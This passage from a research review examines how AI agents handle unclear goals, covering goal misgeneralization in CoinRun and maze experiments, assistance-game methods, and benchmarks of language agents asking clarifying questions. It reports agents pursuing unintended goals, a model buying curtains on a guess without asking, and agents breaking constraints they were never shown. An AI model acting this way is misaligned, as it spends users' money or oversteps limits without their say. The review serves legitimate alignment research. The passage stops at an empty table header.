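When two agents train together, they can learn to rely on signals that nobody else uses. In LILA's second experiment, the two agents tended to take their first step in the same direction every time, but that direction differed between training runs. An assistant from one run might lose track of a principal from another. The silence in experiment 1B is a riskier example. If the assistant takes standing still as a signal to collect one kind of object, a person who stops to think will send that signal by accident.

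Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different principals. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to make the training partner behave more like a person. They built eight simulated builders, trained an assistant with each, and tested every assistant with all eight. Two of the builders, which had learned only to maximise reward, finished almost the whole house within five minutes, while real people finished 42% in that time. The assistants trained with those two builders did worst. The best training partners combined imitation of recorded human play with planning. The recordings came from five people playing 18 episodes, so a fairly small amount of human data was enough to make an assistant that helped strangers.

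A pair could also avoid private signals by relying on signals that each side can work out on its own. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example with four blocks. Two are already stacked, and a person and a robot will each add one. The person wants either an upside-down T, which needs a block on each side of the base, or an L, which needs one beside the base and one on top. Suppose she wants the T, but the robot gives the T a probability of only 0.2.

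She places a block beside the base. A robot that assumes she builds as if she were alone expects her to do this every time if she wants the T and half the time if she wants the L. Its belief in the T rises from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. The L is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she had placed her block on top, the robot's belief in the L would have risen to 1. She cannot get this robot to build the T if its initial belief in the T is below one third.

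A robot does better if it expects the person to choose her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants the L can start on top, which only the L requires, and she loses nothing by doing so because the L needs both blocks anyway. The robot can then take a block beside the base to mean the T. The paper proves that when people can signal without losing anything, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies. But it tested the method only in this block world, and the method depends on the person using the signal, since someone who wants an L and casually starts beside the base would get a T.

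*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how long it takes a human and an assistant to learn what each other's actions mean. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current objective and acts, and the assistant sees only that action and responds. Unlike LILA's assistant, this one observes the reward after each round. The assistant's algorithm learns a separate response to each human action, while the human's algorithm rarely changes what each action means, so that the assistant can keep up.

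The pair's shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best possible reward, then grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant what to do, the shortfall grows only as T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is 100 with the code and 1,000 without it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward in general, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe are different are in fact the same. Even partners who share every reward can find it hard to learn to communicate, and already having a shared language removes much of the difficulty.

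### Helping without inferring the goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a rival approach, in which the assistant maximises the person's empowerment instead of working out what she wants. Empowerment is how much her actions affect what happens later, measured as I(s⁺; a^H | s), the information that her action a^H in the current state s gives about a later state s⁺. If the person can put either of two plates on the table and is equally likely to choose each, her choice gives 1 bit of information about which plate ends up there. With four equally likely plates, it gives 2 bits. A household robot trained this way would clear the way to the shelf so that she could reach more plates, without asking which ones she likes.

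In three simulated kitchens where two cooks prepare food together, the method did better than a baseline that inferred the person's reward. In the most cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for the reward-inferring method and 69 for an assistant that acted at random. The reward-inferring method was a weak baseline, since it also did no better than random, or barely better, in the other two kitchens. The results show that an assistant can help without inferring the goal, but they give little evidence about how it would compare with one that infers the goal as well as AssistanceZero does. The person in these tests was also simulated.

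Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. They object to clarifying questions because these interrupt the programmer. Their method takes programs that people have written and trains the assistant to continue them only as far as another language model can predict the text. The assistant therefore writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This assistant responds to uncertainty by handing back control, which may be the better choice when the person is at the keyboard. It is less useful when the person has left the robot to set the table alone. It also fails when the predictable continuation isn't what this user wants, because the assistant writes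 it without stopping.

People don't always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. Expanding one person's options can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 grid layouts in which an assistant that empowers its user leaves a bystander with less influence. Having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts, but lowered the user's reward across all 106.

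## What agents do when a trained goal becomes ambiguous

LILA and AssistanceZero trained agents on objectives that changed from game to game, so the agents had something to find out in each game. Most reinforcement learning agents train on a single objective. Their training can still leave open what they should do in new situations, because several goals may earn the same reward in every situation they have met. If an agent competently pursues an unintended one of these goals in a new situation, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. They designed most experiments on it to show that agents can learn the wrong goal. But the experiments also test information seeking, because they put an agent in a situation that distinguishes between the goals, where it could look for evidence before committing to one.

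### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, after getting past monsters and other obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

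An agent can often hit the coin by accident just by running right, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that always moved right got it in 55.5%. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score barely changed.

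Limited variation in the coin's position during training greatly changed what agents did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different goals. They gave some levels an end wall the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, the policy went through it and kept moving right. But the value network, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. This disagreement could have signaled that the goal was in doubt, but the agent doesn't consult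 its value network when it acts.

The maze experiments had similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

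In a third maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It could not have learned from its training whether its designers cared about the colour or the shape.

### A choice that can depend on the random seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated this last experiment in a simpler maze, with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

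The network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid went for the green line, while those relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem. On a black background, the agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. If this explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but less consistently than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected.

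Only one of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Retraining shows that the training left the goal open, but an individual agent's behaviour may not. Most of the first 100 agents still reached an object quickly in the ambiguous mazes rather than wandering undecided. A designer who trained only one of them would see a clear preference and might not realise that another seed could have reversed it.

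Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how consistent such preferences are. They trained 108 agents to reach either one coloured shape or two in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score and modelled the agent's choice as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))).

The agents behaved as if they already had a ranking of objects, including ones they had never seen, although they had never had to choose between objects in training. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in the yellow-gem experiment.

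### Following the anti-expert

In most of these tests, the agents had no evidence about which goal was right, but Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that did. It came from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which trained agents to learn from a partner in a 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles.

The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. The first sphere always earns 1. After that, each correct sphere earns 1 and each wrong one earns −1. The order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, and after a mistake it continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. It can work out the order by trying spheres or by watching an expert bot visit them correctly.

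During training, the expert left partway through some episodes, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent earned no reward for following the expert, but it also had to predict the expert's position, which encouraged it to pay attention. It learned to copy the expert's route and typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that stayed for the whole episode and always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent received its past reward as an observation. The researchers wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty at the second sphere, and then explore to find the correct order. Instead, the agent kept following the anti-expert and receiving penalties.

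The experiment used five spheres and 100 random seeds for each type of partner. With an expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. With the anti-expert, it did far worse than it would have by doing nothing or acting at random, either of which usually scores 0 or 1.

Exploring wouldn't have lowered the agent's expected reward either. After a mistake, two of the other four spheres are correct, one in each direction, so a random choice among the four earns 0 on average, while following the anti-expert earns −1. An agent that follows it to ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8. The agent could see the evidence and try another sphere, but it failed to use the evidence even though doing so would have raised its reward immediately.

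The agent probably kept copying the expert because the expert had always been right in training. A penalty during training could mean that the agent had copied badly, but never that it should stop copying. Shah and colleagues report that the agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow. Agents in the magic-wand task did learn to try another feature after a failure, but they had needed to do so in many training episodes.

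### A question with nothing to find out

Asking for information can itself be a misgeneralized goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher written instructions to ask for the values of unknown variables and to answer once it knew them all. These instructions covered expressions with no unknowns, but every worked example had two. When given an expression with none, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?"

In a test with 100 randomly generated sets of examples, the model tended to ask a question even when it didn't need to. Given 9 − 8, for example, it asked for the value of 8. After the user replied that it was 8, the model correctly answered 1. Examples or training tasks that always require a question can't teach a model when to stop asking.

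### No doubt, or no way to act on it

An agent's failure to investigate is informative only if it had a way to investigate. The tests differ greatly in this respect.

| Test | Evidence the agent could get | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with a moved coin | None it could use later in the episode, unless it had a memory | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Yellow gem or red line | None it could use later in the episode | Usually went to the gem |
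| Spheres with an anti-expert | Its own rewards, and the results of trying other spheres | Kept following |
| Arithmetic with no unknowns | Answers from a user, though it needed none | Asked anyway |

The CoinRun and maze agents could only move around, so they couldn't ask which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues' agents saw only the current image and had no memory, and their training episodes ended when they reached the coin or the line. Even if such an agent could represent two candidate goals, it couldn't test one and use the result later in the episode. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent had a memory, so it could in principle have used the fact that the game continued after it reached the right-hand end. These experiments are good evidence about which goals training produces, but weak evidence about whether an agent would investigate if it had a good way to do so. The anti-expert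 experiment is much stronger evidence of a failure to investigate.

Training also gave these agents no reason to doubt their goals, so they had no reason to seek evidence about which goal was intended. In ordinary CoinRun, stopping to check whether the reward came from the coin or the wall would only have delayed it.

Training can include evidence against a wrong goal without changing what the agent learns. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting too many shields even after the monsters were gone. Its training rewards had distinguished apples from shields, but preferring shields had done little harm in short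 episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

Continued learning can correct a wrong goal, but perhaps only after the agent has done damage. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered. An agent that checked its goal first might have avoided the mistake.

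### Finding the levels that distinguish goals

If a few distinguishing levels can correct a goal, a training program could search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by looking for levels where the agent has high regret. For a policy π in level θ, regret is

G(π; θ) = max_{π′} V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all possible policies. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where it could have collected the coin.

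Ordinary training averages over all levels, so it can hide this failure. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that ignores the intended objective in those levels but performs perfectly in all others loses at most 0.01 of average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this agent.

Minimax-regret training instead tries to minimise the agent's regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of these levels it later meets. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. In practice, the program works roughly as follows:

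1. It draws new levels from the usual training distribution and runs the current agent on them.
2. It estimates the agent's regret, for example by subtracting its recent average return from the highest return any earlier version achieved on that level.
3. It stores the levels with the highest regret and discards others.
4. It trains the agent on stored levels, updates their regret estimates, and repeats the process.

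A more advanced version also makes small random changes to stored levels. The designers don't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. In a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training already worked at 1%.

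The strongest method edited levels and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was highly robust in all three mazes whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero, but the calculation relied on a program written for those mazes. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. High returns were hard to achieve by chance in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there. The methods also can't increase the share of distinguishing levels without first finding one or creating one by editing.

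Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. Suppose a household robot's plate counter rewards plates even on evenings when the owner wants the table bare. A robot that left the table bare would have high regret, measured by the counter's reward. The program would then select more of those evenings and train the robot to put plates out.

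In minimax-regret training, the training program, rather than the agent, searches for situations that distinguish between possible goals. The resulting agent may have a better goal, but it has no more reason to ask which goal is intended when it later meets an ambiguity that training didn't cover.

### Handing over to a mentor

Another remedy lets the agent get help after training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right and put it in levels where the coins had been moved. At each step, a rule determined whether the agent asked a mentor for help. If it did, the mentor chose the agent's action for that step. The mentor was another agent, trained on levels with moved coins.

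Trinh and colleagues tested each rule on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking. They didn't subtract reward for asking. Some rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured, for example, by the probability of its preferred action. Others used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. To see how much better a rule could do, they also trained two rules directly on the test levels, which usually isn't possible.

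| Rule for asking | When it asked | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next action | Mostly at the far right wall, rarely near the coin | Better than no help, but worse than asking at random |
| Unusual internal features | Throughout the level, regardless of the coin | About as well as asking at random |
| Trained on test levels, using the image | 11.4% of the time with the coin present, 0% without it | Far better than asking at random |
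| Trained on test levels, using the agent's internal features | 6.1% of the time with the coin present, 13.4% without it, often near ledges | Far better than asking at random |

Any help was better than none, but an agent that asked for help when it was uncertain asked too late. Asking at random worked better, probably because help came earlier in the level. An agent whose learned goal is to run right is certain of its next move when it passes a coin. Its uncertainty is about how to pursue that goal, and is most apparent at the wall, where it can run no further.

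Applying Deep SVDD to the raw image worked barely better than using uncertainty about the next action, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. The rule trained on those features supports this, since it learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, instead of when the coin appeared. If they are right, no rule that relies only on these features could detect that the coin is in an unusual place.

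*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 23 methods and 19 environments, and subtracted reward for using the expert. The methods couldn't practise with the expert before the test. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random again did surprisingly well. Signals based on the agent's action probabilities or the raw scores behind them beat Deep SVDD in ten environments.

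They also trained some rules with access to the expert and the test levels. They report that in 15 of the 19 environments, rules that saw the raw observations generally did better than those that saw only the agent's internal signals. They conclude that an agent trained only to work alone may not develop useful signals of its own uncertainty. But in their formal set-up, the starting positions and environment dynamics change between training and testing while the reward function stays the same, so the agent needs help with how to do the task rather than with what the task is.

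In both studies, the expert takes over the agent's actions without explaining the objective. The CoinRun agent doesn't learn from this help, so it would still run past the next coin. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several goals that fit the training data and deferring to people when these goals conflict. They warn that this system could be too cautious if it acted only when none of the goals conflicted.

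Armstrong and colleagues built a CoinRun agent using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without seeing any rewards, and compared what it saw with its training experience. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels.

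In another version, a person looked at two images, one typical of each candidate goal, and chose the correct one. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, about six percentage points more than when it hedged between the two goals. However, the designers built in the question, and the agent had seen 50 levels with moved coins before it had to choose a goal. An agent that first encounters a moved coin after deployment would have to recognise the ambiguity without that preparation.

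## Whether language agents ask about unclear goals

Most of the CoinRun and maze agents had no way to ask which goal their designers intended, but a language agent can ask. It is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, click on pages or edit files. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses its next step. Its objective comes as a written task, and people often leave out important details. Researchers can imitate such underspecified tasks by removing part of a complete task or making part of it vague, and then observe what the agent does.

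An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear goal may not have noticed that it was unclear, or may have noticed and guessed. It may also ask a question about something else. The best experiments can distinguish these cases and can also show when a guess was good enough.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from software projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing most of the detail, including code snippets and error messages. A coding agent got either the full or the shortened report and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which had the full report. An agent that recognised the gaps would ask about the shortened reports but not the full ones.

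The researchers also varied the instructions. In the neutral version, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest version, they told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Gaps missed, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Gaps missed, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
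| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong instructions, Llama asked questions about 94% of the shortened reports and 93% of the full ones, so we can't tell from its questions whether it had noticed that information was missing. Gopher had the same problem when it asked for the value of 6. Claude Sonnet 4 did distinguish between the two kinds of report, especially when the instructions pushed it to ask. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question in this test, although it was able to. It asked about six per task in another test where Vijayvargiya and colleagues required questions.

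Because the rates change so much with the wording, they partly measure how a model responds to an invitation to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would count as having missed the gap.

### Acting on a task that reads "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 400 moments from partway through recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the entire task description with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions and the current observation. They then prompted each of five models to give its reasoning, followed by either an action or a question for the user.

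GPT-5.6 Sol asked for task information in 63.3% of its responses in ScienceWorld, 18.7% in ALFWorld and 5.4% in WebShop, and acted without asking in the rest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked at similar rates, 56.7%, 22.5% and 3.0% respectively. Qwen3.5-Plus and two smaller Qwen models asked in at most 10.7% of their responses in any environment.

Whether a model asked depended heavily on whether the next step looked obvious. For example, an ALFWorld agent that has just carried a phone to a closed safe would naturally open the safe next. At steps like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted instead of asking 99.7% of the time, compared with only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. The task was equally unreadable in both cases, so the model seems to ask mainly when it doesn't know what to do next. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent was uncertain at the wall, where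 it could run no further, rather than at the coin.

Some of the models noticed that they lacked the user's requirements and acted anyway. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label the reasoning behind each action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted 960 times in WebShop and acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of those responses. GPT-5.4 labeled all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged missing requirements in only 1.4% of its WebShop actions, but its written reasoning was typically about 100 characters long, so it may have noticed them more often than it wrote down.

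In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, and the record showed that the previous action had selected grey. The model noted that nobody had stated the user's goal, but reasoned that it should buy, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought the curtains. It treated its own apparent click as evidence of what the user wanted. The guess had some basis, because the task was readable when grey was selected in the recorded run. But the record doesn't show that grey was right or that the user had no other requirements, and the model could have asked before spending the user's money.

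Training may encourage agents to act without checking the task, because a model that learns to imitate recorded actions can often predict the next one from what has just happened. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on recorded actions, then gave them new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, the share of responses that repeated the recorded action rose from 2.6% before training to 42.9% after it. Some of that rise could come from learning the required output format, but the share also rose between the 20th and the 800th training step in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Practice at restating the task didn't solve the problem. For example, one model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

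### When a guess is good enough

Liu and colleagues also tested tasks that were less extreme than "xxxx" and only lacked a requirement. They compared the full task with the incomplete one, with and without the option of asking, and ran 150 complete episodes for each model, environment and condition. GPT-5.4 judged whether each question concerned the missing requirement. If it did, the agent received the whole original task, and otherwise it got an empty reply. The agent therefore learned nothing by asking where to find an object, so this design separates questions about the goal from questions about the world unusually well.

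The table gives success rates for the three strongest models, scored against the original task.

| Model | Environment | Full task | Damaged, could ask | Damaged, couldn't ask | Episodes with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ALFWorld | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
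| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ALFWorld | 91.3% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ScienceWorld | 83.3% | 58.7% | 48.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | WebShop | 40.7% | 24.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ALFWorld | 88.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ScienceWorld | 76.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | WebShop | 24.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 0% |

Across all five models, agents asked no questions in 82.2% of the episodes in which they could ask. In ALFWorld, not asking was mostly sensible. The researchers had cut descriptions such as "put a kettle in the shelf" down to "kettle shelf", but the strong models still guessed correctly so often that asking could hardly have helped and would have wasted the user's time.

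ScienceWorld is different. One kind of task tells the agent to choose a red box if a measured temperature is above 150°C and a green box if it is below. The damaged version mentions only "the box" in both cases, so the agent can do the whole experiment correctly and still be unable to work out which box the user wants. An answer is most valuable when the agent thinks both boxes are equally likely. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol asked in only about a fifth of its ScienceWorld episodes. It succeeded with the full task and failed with the damaged one in 62 matched pairs of episodes, and it never asked in 59 of those failures. In some of the failures that Liu and colleagues inspected, it picked a different box from the one it had picked when it had the rule.

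In WebShop, the damaged tasks contained conflicting requirements, such as two different sizes for the same rug. None of the three models asked a question in 150 episodes, although Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded only a third as often as with the full task. Asking could probably have prevented some of these failures.

### Missing goals, missing context and missing limits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, wrote full versions of 48 computer tasks, then blurred or removed one of three things: the goal (what result the user wants), the context (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). Goals and constraints are both part of what the user wants, while context is mostly about the world. Each of five models ran every version three times with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160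 runs.

The table shows how often each model asked for information or permission, averaged over the four harnesses. The last column is the success rate for all models together, which was 76.5% with the full task. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all its constraints.

| What was unclear | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Success |
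|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 15% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 35% | 32% | 17% | 34% | 41% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 14% | 20% | 3% | 8% | 14% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 14% | 21% | 13% | 20% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 10% | 8% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 33.7% |
| Constraint, missing | 9% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0.0% |

Every model asked most often when the goal was missing altogether, which is some evidence that the models ask in response to uncertainty about the goal. In a task about folder permissions, for example, GLM-5.3 listed its tools and read the policy, then stopped before changing anything and wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action."

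Models asked much less about ambiguous goals. In one task, the full version asked for a count of the lines in a file, the ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gave little more than the file's location. An agent can always produce some summary, so the ambiguous request gives it less reason to stop and ask. A summary that fits the request still counts as a failure if it isn't a line count, so the low success rate doesn't mean that the agents acted unreasonably.

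Nobody answered the agents' questions in this benchmark, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. For each run they computed

J_clar = (1 − C) · J + C · F,

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, C is 1 if the agent asked, and F is the average success of the same model and harness on the full task. A run without a question keeps its result, and a run with one gets the result the agent would be expected to achieve with complete information. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, and from 25.0% to 31.6% when it is ambiguous. These figures are optimistic, since they assume a perfect answer and ignore any harm done before the question.

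Runs with missing constraints are the hardest to interpret. Across all 48 tasks, agents asked in only 4.9% of these runs. They finished 77.5% of them, about as many as with the full task, and every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't seen. But in one scheduling task, the agent had little reason to suspect a rule. The full version forbade opening protected profiles and validation files. The version with missing constraints dropped this rule and suggested using "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which steered the agent towards breaking it. The versions with ambiguous constraints are better evidence. In the same scheduling task, the ambiguous version still prohibited clearly secret material but presented the protected files as useful for the final submission, so the agent had a visible reason to check. Agents asked in only 5.8% of all runs with ambiguous constraints.

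The harness affected how often agents asked as much as the model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of these runs with NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with OpenClaw (19.4%) than with NullClaw (10.5%). One harness, Codex, ran in a mode meant for work without a person present, where a question might well go unanswered. A figure for how often a model asks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the harness and its settings.

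### Asking about the wrong thing

A model that recognises a gap may still not ask a useful question. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this step separately. It gives a model a reasoning problem that lacks one piece of information and checks whether the model picks the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked the right question 91.3% of the time on school mathematics problems, but only 49.9% on logic problems and 42.3% on planning problems. GPT-4o scored 86.8%, 27.4% and 24.5% respectively. These models are old, and the missing information is a fact about the problem rather than what somebody wants. Still, the results show that a model can be good at identifying what is missing in one kind of problem and poor at it in another.

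The smaller models in Liu and colleagues' damaged tasks often asked the wrong question. Qwen3-32B asked a question in 38.7% of its ScienceWorld episodes but obtained the missing requirement in only 4.0%. Qwen3-8B asked in 54.7% and obtained it in 12.7%. Counting questions alone would make both models look more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol, which asked in 21.3% of its episodes and obtained the requirement every time.

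Vijayvargiya and colleagues separated questions about how the program should behave, or what was going wrong, from questions about which files to change. File locations are facts about the world that an agent can usually find by searching the code. When the researchers required agents to ask questions, nearly all conversations covered the behaviour or the error. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama also obtained file locations in about 30% of tasks, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only for what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details the user didn't know.

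Useful answers made a large difference. When the models were given a shortened report and required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. Part of this gap comes from how the models used the answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got file locations from the user and then searched the code for them anyway. It fixed 52.4% of the problems for which it had obtained a location and 55.4% of the others. If an answer doesn't change what an agent does, the question is weak evidence that the agent was trying to learn.

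The simulated user probably makes all these agents look better than they would with real people. It replies immediately, answers from a complete report, and keeps answering however many questions it gets. Real people may not have decided what they want until somebody asks them.

### What an answer is worth early and late

Someone who asks for a quarterly report may mean fiscal quarters or calendar quarters. An agent that asks at the second step loses almost nothing, while one that asks after 30 steps may have to rebuild its tables. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this effect by delivering the answer themselves, whether or not the agent would have asked:

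1. They ran the agent on the complete task and recorded the average number of actions it took, B.
2. They removed one piece of information from the task and switched off the agent's question tool.
3. After a fraction t of the usual number of actions, at action max(1, ⌊B · t⌋), they inserted a message in which the user supplied the missing piece. They used values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for t.
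4. They compared the results with runs that had the information from the start and runs that never got it.

For example, if a task usually takes 20 actions, the earliest message arrives at action 2 and the latest at action 18. The table shows the results when the missing piece was the goal. Each figure is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
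|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
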